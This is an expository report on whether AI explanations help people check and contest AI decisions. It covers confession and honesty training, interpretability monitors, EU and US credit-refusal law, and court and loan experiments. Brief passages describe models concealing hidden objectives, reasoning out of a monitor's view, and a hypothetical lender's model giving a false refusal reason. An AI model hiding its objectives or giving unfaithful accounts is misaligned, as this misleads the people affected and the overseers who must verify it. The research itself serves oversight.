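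In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan tested whether honesty taught on easy cases spreads to harder ones. They trained models to admit simple factual mistakes when asked, and the models also became more likely to disclose a hidden objective that the researchers had instructed them to pursue. This is encouraging because developers can produce plenty of factual mistakes to train on but have no examples of objectives they have failed to discover. However, the hidden objectives came from an instruction, which a model can repeat. A model might be much less able to state an objective it had picked up gradually in training.

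In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated weights, for example counting natural light twice as much as quiet. The training examples showed choices but did not state the weights. Because the researchers knew the weights, they could check the model's account of them without relying on a predictor. The model described its weights with some accuracy, and further training on such descriptions made it more accurate, including on choices that the researchers had not trained it to make. Mayne and colleagues cite this and the work on confessions as signs that training might make explanations more faithful in general, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for a model with something to gain from a false account.

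A confession is easier to use than an explanation because it answers a narrow question, whether the model broke a rule, and an investigator can often check the answer against a log of what the model did. An explanation such as "I chose this applicant because of her experience" gives the investigator nothing so definite to check. Someone looking for faults in an agent's work may find a true report that it skipped the tests more useful than a fluent account of its strategy. But a confession may not help someone who wants to know why a decision was made, because the system may have broken no rule.

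### Text read from internal activity

All the methods so far depend on what the model writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his team at Anthropic expects a model's writing to become a weaker check, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the models for which Mayne and colleagues found useful self-explanations are at least a generation older than these.

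An alternative is to translate the model's internal activity into words. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms these in a series of layers before it produces each word. If a tool could identify the concepts that the numbers in the middle layers represent, an engineer could compare them with the model's own explanation. Suppose the used-car model's explanation mentions the mileage, but the tool finds "showroom" and "indoors" while the model is computing its verdict. The engineer would have reason to doubt the explanation, even without thinking to change the photographs.

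The team has built one such tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later stage would change if each number in an earlier one changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the result to read out concepts from the layers in between. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the internal activity into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out words that appear in the readings for no good reason. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They ask readers to treat this as an early result shared among colleagues.

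The tools need such filtering because they can list concepts that played no part in the decision. A model may represent a concept without using it. For example, a model looking at photographs of a showroom very likely represents the showroom somewhere, whether or not that affects its decision. Tools that describe internal activity in whole sentences produce more readable output, but those sentences, like a model's self-explanations, can be fluent and wrong.

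Lindsey nevertheless thinks that translating internal activity into text is proving workable, more so than the team's older aim of explaining a model's mechanisms completely. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on these tools on its deployed models, but in December 2026 the team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

At that level of reliability, these readings may be most useful for suggesting experiments. If a reading mentions the showroom, the engineer can replace the photograph with one taken outdoors and see whether the verdict changes. The conclusion then depends on the model's behaviour, and a spurious reading wastes only a query. This method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which for most commercial systems only the company that built them has.

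## Explanations owed to people: refused credit and court rulings

Engineers can check an explanation by changing the input or examining the model's internal activity, but someone refused a loan can usually do neither. They depend on what the lender tells them and on whoever can make the lender answer.

Accountability means that one party has to answer to another for what it did, and the other can question the answer, judge it and impose a consequence. A bank may have to answer to a credit applicant, a regulator or a court, and the consequence may be a new decision, compensation or a fine. A scoring model cannot be fined, so the party that answers is always a person or an organisation, even when an AI system writes the answer.

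An explanation is one part of what a person needs to contest a decision. Suppose a letter tells an applicant that the bank refused her because she missed two payments in March, but she has statements proving she made both. Without the letter, she would not have known to send them. But the letter doesn't establish that the missed payments were the bank's real reason. Checking that requires the record of what the system received and calculated. Someone must also be able to make the bank reconsider, or she may prove the error and still not get the loan.

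### Ten euros a month

The leading European Union case on automated refusals is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract that cost ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her, however, suggested very good credit.

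An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself sufficiently, and the ruling became final. The company then told CK nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK had to go to court again.

The court in Vienna asked an expert what CK should receive. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

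The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this duty, and a complicated system does not excuse a company from it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

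They also said that if CK's real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the explanation was accurate, but the judgment does not require this. She therefore has a right to a true explanation, but no clear right to the evidence she would need to check it.

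A regulator or a court may be able to check for her. If a company considers the information a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The judgment came more than five years after CK won in Austria, and the case then went back to Vienna for a decision on what the company had to do.

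The duty is restricted to decisions that a machine makes alone, but the same court has interpreted that restriction loosely. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the business that buys the score "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the customer. A credit agency therefore still has the duty even if the phone operator formally made the decision.

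### Two newer European rules

Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states put into effect through their own laws, has also given borrowers the right to ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay, points out that this right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the machine does not decide alone. Borrowers can also give their own view, ask for a person to step in, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision, which could lead to a remedy.

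The other rule, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, covers significant decisions based on certain systems the Act lists as high-risk, including systems that assess creditworthiness and some that courts use. If someone believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so the GDPR will usually govern a fully automated refusal of credit.

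It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation then moved the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that Article 86 does not yet cover any system. A refused borrower can rely on Article 86 with confidence only from December 2027.

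### Specific reasons in the United States

The American duty is decades older and concentrates on the reasons themselves. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let lenders simply say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of a car was a main reason for refusing a loan, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment.

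These requirements are the same whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network produced the decision. The lender has to name the factor that counted against the applicant but need not explain how or why it did.

Whether a reason is accurate also depends on the comparison used to choose it. Under the commentary, a lender may pick the main reasons from a scoring system in several ways. For example, it may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods give different reasons in this invented example.

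| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who narrowly passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 19 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is eight points on credit history when she is compared with people who narrowly passed, but ten points on income when she is compared with everyone. A refusal letter could accurately give either reason, but each would lead her to gather different evidence.

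The Act does not require the lender to reconsider. An applicant can sue a lender that breaks the rules on giving reasons, and under a separate law she can dispute mistakes in her credit report. If the reason is accurate and the lender was allowed to use it, she learns only what to change before applying again.

### A letter with the wrong reason

Suppose a lender uses a language model to write its refusal letters. The model receives the applicant's file and the word "refused", and it writes that her income is too low for the repayments. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the scoring system actually marked her down for her postcode.

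A letter giving income as the reason would not satisfy the GDPR, because the lender has to explain the procedure "actually applied". It would also fail Regulation B, because income was not the factor that decided the score. The directive requires an explanation of the assessment itself, so a letter describing an assessment that never took place should fail there too. Article 86 is less explicit. A lender might describe the system's role correctly, for example by saying that its score was decisive, but give the wrong reason for the score. Still, a letter that leaves out the deciding factor can hardly count as a meaningful account of the decision's main elements.

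The rules are therefore fairly clear, but it is hard to catch a lender that breaks them. An applicant who reads a sensible sentence about her income has no reason to doubt it. Even a model's account of its own decision can mislead in a particular case, and the model writing the refusal letter did not make the decision. In CK's case, the contradiction between a good score and a refusal revealed the problem. A competent language model that knew about the refusal would have removed that contradiction by writing reasons to match the refusal.

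The Court's suggestion about different data is helpful because it produces a statement that someone can test. If the lender writes that another 200 euros a month would have secured the loan, a regulator can enter the higher income and run the system again. But a true statement can still leave out what matters. If a different postcode would also have reversed the refusal, a lender that mentions only the income hides the factor that the applicant might have contested. The duty to let people understand which of their data the system used gives some protection against this.

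Lenders could avoid much of the problem by taking the reasons from the scoring system and using the language model only to put them into plain words. They would also have to keep the inputs, the result and the version of the system that produced it. Otherwise a regulator who doubted a letter could not rerun the decision to check it.

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

Courts are a good place to study accountability because a higher court can overturn a wrong ruling if the losing side appeals. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports an experiment on trust by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation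 of how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received none.

Both explanations increased trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. People also became less inclined to appeal.

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1–7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
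| How it reached the recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers regard this as good news for courts, and it may be. But they asked people to imagine an unfavourable ruling, and the reported results do not distinguish correct rulings from mistaken ones. The explanation may have spared people an appeal they would have lost, but if the ruling was wrong, it made them more likely to accept a mistake that a higher court could have corrected.

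The middle row of the table is the most troubling because a description of how an AI tool works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, even though that description could be identical for someone with an excellent case for appeal and someone with none. This is 86% of the 0.93-point drop among people who learned how the AI had reached its recommendation. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to require information that would help a person decide whether to appeal.

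The researchers' own analysis supports this. They found that the explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the process was fair, and that a sense of respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. But a polite text with no real information might produce some of the same feeling, and none of the three groups received such a placebo explanation.

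It is also uncertain how much of this would carry over to real cases. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. A real litigant has money or liberty at stake, and may have a lawyer who reads the ruling more critically. *AI and justice*, a Nuffield Foundation review published in July 2026, found no UK study of how using AI to help handle legal problems affected the people who had them. Evaluations had instead asked the people who operate the systems about their experience.

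In *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making*, Dancy and Zalnieriute (2026) draw on interviews with judges and lawyers. They describe transparency as essential to the courts' accountability and warn that relying on predictive AI tools is not always compatible with transparency. If transparency is valuable because it exposes rulings to scrutiny, a rise in trust is the wrong thing to measure, because reading the reasons for a ruling should increase people's trust in it only if the reasons are good.

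### Lenders who would rather not know

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real loans of 10,000 dollars. An AI had classified one of two borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. In the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned to recruit 2,500 people, who would approve either both loans or only one. A response that the researchers picked at random would determine whether the real borrowers got their money.

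Some participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. The plan had three versions of the explanation. The first vaguely described how a neural network predicts risk, the second added the financial factors behind the high-risk label, and the third also showed the contributions of race and sex. Chan calculated these contributions with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The explanations were therefore closer to a report of the calculation than to a language model's account of it.

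When the explanation showed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override it. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, the share who treated the two borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. That works out to a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so most people still followed the AI.

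The AI's forecasts may have been right even when people overrode its advice, which Chan describes as the choice that maximised profit. But American law forbids lenders to count race or sex against an applicant, so a recommendation that does so can be challenged even if it predicts repayment accurately. People could not have seen this problem from the recommendation alone. Explanations helped accountability more clearly here than in the court experiment, because people objected to a specific improper ground once they could see it.

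Participants were less keen to see an explanation when it might cost them money. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. Altiorem reports that those with the repayment bonus sought out predictions more often but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations (about 54%, up from 45%). The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, gives a gap of about ten points when the choice made people think about checking for fairness.

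People with the repayment bonus apparently avoided learning about discrimination so that they could follow the profitable advice with a clear conscience. To test whether they had simply found the explanations a waste of time, Chan replaced race and sex with arbitrary details (odd or even phone numbers, in the registered plan), and the gap almost vanished.

A bank's loan officers have much the same incentive. If the explanation is optional and only the staff can see it, those who gain from not reading it are the most likely to skip it. This is a practical argument for giving explanations to applicants and auditors, who earn nothing from the loan.

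Chan also let participants punish each other. Under the registered plan, they could pay one cent for each dollar they took from someone else's bonus, up to ten dollars. On average, they took 13.3% of earnings from people with the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and sex had affected it. The punishers evidently did not accept deliberate ignorance as an excuse. This part of the experiment had, on a small scale, everything that accountability needs, including someone with the power to impose a penalty.

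A second experiment suggests another reason to give explanations to the applicant. Participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, although an explanation should have become more valuable, since they could now learn from it whether the AI had misjudged the gap. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through this reasoning.

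In a real application, only the borrower knows about the certificate, so she can correct the lender's information if she learns that the gap counted against her. But borrowers generally have to make a request to use the European rights, and those who make the same mistake as Chan's participants may not think it worth asking.

### Which challenges to count

An explanation improves accountability if it leads people to contest more of the wrong decisions. The total number of challenges is a poor measure of this. In an invented example, a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 30% of those wrongly refused complain, as do 30% of those rightly refused. One kind of explanation makes everyone equally less likely to complain, while another gives the real reason for each refusal, so that people can judge whether they have a case.

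| | Wrong refusals challenged (of 100) | Sound refusals challenged (of 900) | All challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Soothing explanation | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Informative explanation | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Both explanations reduce complaints, so both would look successful in a survey of how many people intended to complain. But the soothing explanation leaves ten more wrong refusals unchallenged, while the informative one doubles the number of wrong refusals that people contest. The drop in the Dublin experiment fits either pattern.

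The share of wrong refusals that are challenged is a better measure than the number of challenges, because a duty to explain may also change what lenders do beforehand. A bank that has to print "postcode" in thousands of letters might stop using postcodes. Wrong refusals would then become rarer, and so would challenges, even if the letters helped every wronged applicant to complain. Chan's results are a reason not to expect too much of this effect, which depends on someone at the bank having to look at the reasons.

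Defenders of the court explanations could reply that acceptance is valuable too. Someone who has lost fairly and understands why can save the cost of an appeal and get on with her life. Judges who hear fewer hopeless appeals have more time for the good ones, and a legal system can't function unless most people accept rulings that go against them. Treating the losing side with respect is also right in itself, whether or not it reduces appeals.

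These benefits can justify even an explanation that fails the test. In the example, the soothing explanation prevents 90 pointless challenges but leaves ten more wrong refusals uncontested. It does more good than harm if an uncontested wrong refusal is less than nine times as bad as a pointless challenge. That could well be true of a phone contract for ten euros a month, but it is much harder to believe of a prison sentence. The informative explanation avoids this trade-off because it prevents 180 pointless challenges and also exposes more of the mistakes.

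## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a stronger test would need

Neither the Dublin experiment nor Chan's measured the share of wrong refusals that people challenge. The other experiments measured different things, so their results are hard to compare. The table lists them, with a dash where there is no figure for how often the AI was right.

| Case | Who explains, to whom | AI accuracy | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
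|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and colleagues, innovation proposals | GPT-4, to experts and students | – | Bare recommendation | Following the advice | Up 12 points on subjective rejections; fewer correct overrides |
| Xu and colleagues, moles | GPT-4V, to lay people | 83.3% | Bare diagnosis | Accuracy | +2.9 points, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, skin conditions | GPT-4V, to family doctors | about 79% | Bare diagnosis | Accuracy | −8.1 points, not significant |
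| Spitzer and colleagues, scans | GPT-4, to radiologists | 80%, against 75% | Shorter output | Accuracy | +7.2 points; not significant with equal advice |
| Mishra and colleagues, used cars | GPT-5.1, to car buyers | 75% | Bare verdict | Agreement and recovery | +4.7 and −2.3 points |
| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to lay people | 60% | Bare answer | Accuracy | No significant difference |
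| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | ChatGPT-5, to lay people | 60% | Bare answer | Agreement and recovery | +26.7 and +20 points |
| Lim and colleagues, planted errors | GPT-5, to students | – | Other formats | Picking the faulty step | 95.5% step by step, 57.1% with a plan |
| Joshi, coding agent | GPT-4-based report, to developers | 26 of 32 failures classified correctly | Raw log | Naming the root cause | 89%, against 42% |
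| Merker and colleagues, robot arm | Robot, to 12 people | Always correct | No guidance | Change in reward | +0.021, against −0.018 |
| Mayne and colleagues, changed cases | 18 models, to other models | – | No explanation | Predicting the next answer | +3.8 to +10.8 points |
| Hong and Roth, follow-up questions | GPT-4, to 28 volunteers | – | Their own earlier guesses | Predicting the next answer | +2.0 points |
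| Dublin researchers, court rulings | Text about a court's AI, to 859 adults | – | No explanation | Intention to appeal (1–7) | 4.33, against 5.26 |
| Chan, loans | Breakdown of the AI's calculation, to acting loan officers | – | No disclosure of race and sex | Treating borrowers equally | +7.4 points |

### What tracks success

Of the differences in the table, whether an explanation gave readers new information is the most closely associated with success. In the four clearest successes, the text gave readers information they could not easily have found for themselves. It included a comment on every option in the LSAT questions, the cause of the coding agent's failure, the feature neglected in the robot arm's demonstrations, and the part that race and sex had played in the biased loan recommendations. Explanations of moles and used cars mostly described what people could already see, and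 they brought small gains or gains with matching losses.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because with the coding agent and the robot arm the new information was more or less the answer. And the innovation proposals are a counterexample. The rationale gave screeners new information, GPT-4's reasons for rejecting a proposal on quality, but it made them less likely to overrule a wrong rejection.

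The idea that explanations help when readers can check the reasons given fits some of the results. An LSAT question and an arithmetic solution contain everything a reader needs to do that, while a photograph of a mole does not show the biopsy result. But a visual puzzle also contains everything needed, and explanations did not measurably help with those. Nobody scored in advance how easy these explanations were to check.

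Readers' expertise is a poor predictor of whether explanations help them. Lay people gained most on the LSAT questions, the family doctors gained nothing measurable from the reasons, and MIT Solve's experts followed GPT-4's rejections about as readily as students did. Expertise in the particular task is probably what matters, but only some of the studies measured it.

The AI's error rate can't fully explain the differences, because the two tasks that Cohen and colleagues set had the same AI accuracy and opposite results. The error rate still affects how to interpret a gain in accuracy. The car buyers in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues overrode 30.5% of all verdicts, and more than two thirds of those verdicts were right, so overriding less would have raised their scores. Xu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which the AI's accuracy seemed to determine whether it helped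 or harmed. Doctors' accuracy differed between light and dark skin, and the gap shrank with an AI that was right 84% of the time and grew with one that was right 47% of the time.

The table can't show which difference matters. Four yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 16 ways, more than the number of rows, and the rows also differ in task, model and outcome. Only an experiment that changes one of these at a time could separate their effects.

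### What reviews of many experiments add

The best-known synthesis is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and the meta-analysis covers AI advice in general. A separate meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite is closer to the question here. It found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because they pool older systems, and an average over highlighted words, heat maps and prose is weak evidence of what a current model's prose can do.

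In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a later review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two databases up to December 2025. Of the 729 results, only 22 were peer-reviewed experiments that used objective data to measure whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty of the 22 had novice participants, and seven used a simulated AI. The review reports positive effects for second opinions and for measures that make people think before accepting advice, but no effect for explanations that show similar examples or important features.

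The 22 studies differ in what they measure. Ten score only whether the final decision follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. Another ten also use the answer the person gave before seeing the advice, and count only the cases where the advice could have made a difference. The remaining two assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose two car buyers each see 20 wrong verdicts and end up right on eight, a recovery rate of 40%. The beginner would have been right on only ten of the 20 alone and kept eight of those right answers, or 80%. The experienced buyer would have been right on all 20 and kept 40%. The recovery rate mixes knowledge of cars with resistance to bad advice, and the second approach separates them. It would have helped with the family doctors, who looked resilient partly because they had so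 few right answers to lose.

To measure resistance, researchers must ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, which may itself change how they use it. A good compromise would be to ask a random half of the participants for a first answer, then report agreement and recovery for everyone and resistance for that half.

### Isolating what the reasons add

The most basic requirement is a control group that sees the same recommendation without reasons, which the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues lacked. The recommendations also have to be equally good in every group, unlike those in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. The simplest way to do this is to have the model produce each verdict and its reasons once, in advance, and hide the reasons from the control group. This also works for a model that reasons before it answers, because both groups get the verdict that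 the reasoning produced. Researchers should also tell both groups the same thing about the AI's record, because an accuracy figure can affect trust by itself. In their first puzzle experiment, for example, Cohen and colleagues told people that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

To test whether the content of the reasons matters, a study needs a third group, besides those that see the real reasons or a bare recommendation. This group sees a placebo explanation of the same length and tone, such as "The price is high in view of the car's overall characteristics and condition." If the real reasons do no better than the placebo, people are responding to the presence of a text, whatever its content. Because such a placebo takes as long to read, it would also have shown whether the screeners at MIT Solve followed GPT-4 because of its arguments or because they had less time left for the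 application.

Two findings suggest that placebo explanations may do well. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations raised trust. Zewe reports that lay people in the study of moles found vague or generic explanations more convincing. But among the cases here, only Lukassen and colleagues used a placebo, and their readers were language models.

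### Crossing right and wrong with faithful and unfaithful

None of these controls tests whether it matters that an explanation is faithful, meaning true of the system. The AI's verdict can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, so a complete test needs all four combinations. The table illustrates them with the model that calls a car overpriced whenever the photographs show a showroom.

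| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car is overpriced | "The photographs show an indoor background." | "The mileage is high." |
| The car is fairly priced | "The photographs show an indoor background." | "The mileage is high." |

The bottom row shows whether faithfulness helps people catch mistakes. A buyer who learns that the verdict depends on the background has good reason to ignore the verdict. The top row shows the drawback, since the same buyer will also ignore the verdict when it is right. If faithful explanations raise recovery by ten points and lower agreement by ten, they have only made people trust the AI less.

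In this example the faithful explanation is also the absurd one, so the comparison could not separate the effect of faithfulness from that of plausibility. Researchers would need faithful and unfaithful explanations that sound equally sensible. They could get these by training a model to give each factor a weight they have chosen, as Plunkett, Morris and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the model gives a used car's mileage a heavy weight and ignores the number of previous owners, an explanation that cites either factor sounds reasonable, and the researchers know which one is faithful.

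Existing studies have come closest to testing whether explanations give the model's actual reasons by grading whether the explanations are correct. But "The mileage is high" can be true of the car even if mileage didn't affect the model's output. Correctness is also hard to grade consistently. The three dermatologists who rated the explanations for Xu and colleagues reached only fair to moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

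### Errors, incentives and plans made in advance

Lim and colleagues planted errors because they could not control where a model's natural errors would fall. They also kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, and natural errors are more likely on the problems they discarded. A stronger test would use both natural errors that experts have located and planted errors in comparable solutions. If people find both kinds equally often, researchers can keep using planted errors, which take much less work.

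Reporting agreement and recovery separately guards against mistaking trust for understanding, as the results from Mishra and colleagues show. Between their barest display and their fullest, which added explanations and separate verdicts on photographs and specifications, agreement rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and recovery fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If people simply followed the AI more, whatever it advised, the two rates would move by equal amounts in opposite directions. They moved by 9.6 and 8.4 points. Accuracy rose by five points, which on its own would look like better judgment.

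The same experiment shows the value of preregistration, which means publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting data. Mishra and colleagues predicted that separate verdicts would help most when photographs and specifications pointed in different directions. The estimate went the other way, and readers can see that the prediction failed because it was registered. The plan also shows that they chose a one-sided test for their main finding before seeing the data. The effect of explanations on accuracy was significant in that test (p = 0.025), but the two-sided 95% interval just touched the value for no effect, so the finding would deserve much less confidence if they had chosen the test afterwards. A registered plan would have been useful at MIT Solve too, where the researchers' account of the same decisions changed between 2024 and 2026.

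Real stakes matter because people check more when being right is worth more, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their maze study. The car buyers received a flat £2.50, and nobody told them after each listing whether they had been right. Someone spending her own money, or using the same tool every week, has more reason to check and more chance to learn when the tool fails.

Repeated use can also make people careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people judge 50 short biographies in ten blocks of five, with one wrong AI prediction in each block. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, they estimated from a regression that over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to ten. The researchers expected that splitting the work into short sessions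 at least an hour apart would prevent this, but it did not, except perhaps among people who saw no explanations. Participants also complained about the number of sessions. The details are uncertain with so few people, but an average over one long session may not show how people use an AI when they first encounter it or after they have formed a habit.

Current models make fewer mistakes, which makes recovery harder to test. To show each person four natural mistakes, researchers need 16 cases if the AI is right 75% of the time, but 80 if it is right 95% of the time. They can include more of the cases where the AI failed, as Cohen and colleagues did, but then the AI seems less reliable to participants than it is.

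### How many people it takes

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 30% with a bare recommendation to 40% with an explanation. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgments needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353.

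The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no outcomes vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference to detect.

The formula applies only if all 353 judgments are independent, which would require 353 people who each see one mistake. If each person sees four, each extra judgment adds less information, because someone who trusts the AI once will probably trust it again. With m mistakes per person and a correlation ρ between one person's judgments, researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments. For m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, which means about 671 judgments, or 168 people, per condition.

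| Correlation within a person | 2 mistakes each | 4 mistakes each | 8 mistakes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 people | 88 people | 44 people |
| 0.1 | 194 | 115 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 229 | 168 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 265 | 221 | 199 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a sensible precaution. In the data of Mishra and colleagues, differences in trust partly cancel out in participants' overall scores, because a trusting person does better on the 12 listings where the AI is right and worse on the four where it is wrong. These differences would not cancel out in the recovery rate. The overall scores could therefore understate the correlation. Their standard deviation was 0.115, and luck alone would produce about 0.12 if everyone had the same 64% chance of judging each of the 16 listings correctly, which suggests a correlation much lower than 0.3.

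Mistakes vary, as do the people judging them. In the same data, listings varied widely in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.93 on the log-odds scale. If people judge an average listing correctly 64% of the time, they would judge one that is a standard deviation harder correctly about 41% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation easier about 82% of the time. If explanations also help more with some mistakes than with others, a handful of mistakes can't represent the rest, however many people judge them.

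Suppose an explanation raises recovery by ten points on average, but its effect varies across mistakes with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that it helps with about three mistakes in four. Sampling k mistakes then contributes a standard error of 15 ÷ √k points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, a study needs a total standard error below about 3.6 points. The choice of mistakes alone contributes 7.5 points with four mistakes and 3.75 with 16, so no number of participants would be enough in either case. If each person sees four of the mistakes, a study with 40 mistakes needs roughly 300 people per condition, and one with 100 needs about 204.

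Existing studies are much smaller than a stronger test would need to be. In the LSAT experiment, 20 people per group judged the same four mistakes, for a total of 80 judgments per group. If each person's judgments have a correlation of 0.3, an experiment of this size has about a 16% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, and only differences of around 20 points or more reach significance. Cohen and colleagues observed a rise of exactly 20 points. It may be real, but experiments this small tend to overstate the effects they find.

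The used-car experiment gives a more precise estimate because it has 480 judgments of wrong verdicts with explanations and 480 without. Its 95% interval for the effect of explanations corresponds to a recovery rate of roughly 32% to 44% with explanations, compared with 40% without them. A ten-point improvement is therefore unlikely for that task and that kind of explanation.

Samples of this size are feasible. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, though the number varied widely. Two conditions of 168 people would take 336 participants, only slightly more than that average, and two conditions of 300 would take 600, about twice the average.

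### Language models as participants

Replacing participants with language models would make large samples almost free. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried this with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. The models improved a classifier using explanations, learned a rule from explanations, classified people's incomes with AI advice, rated suggestions for getting a loan approved, and said how likely they were to watch a recommended film.

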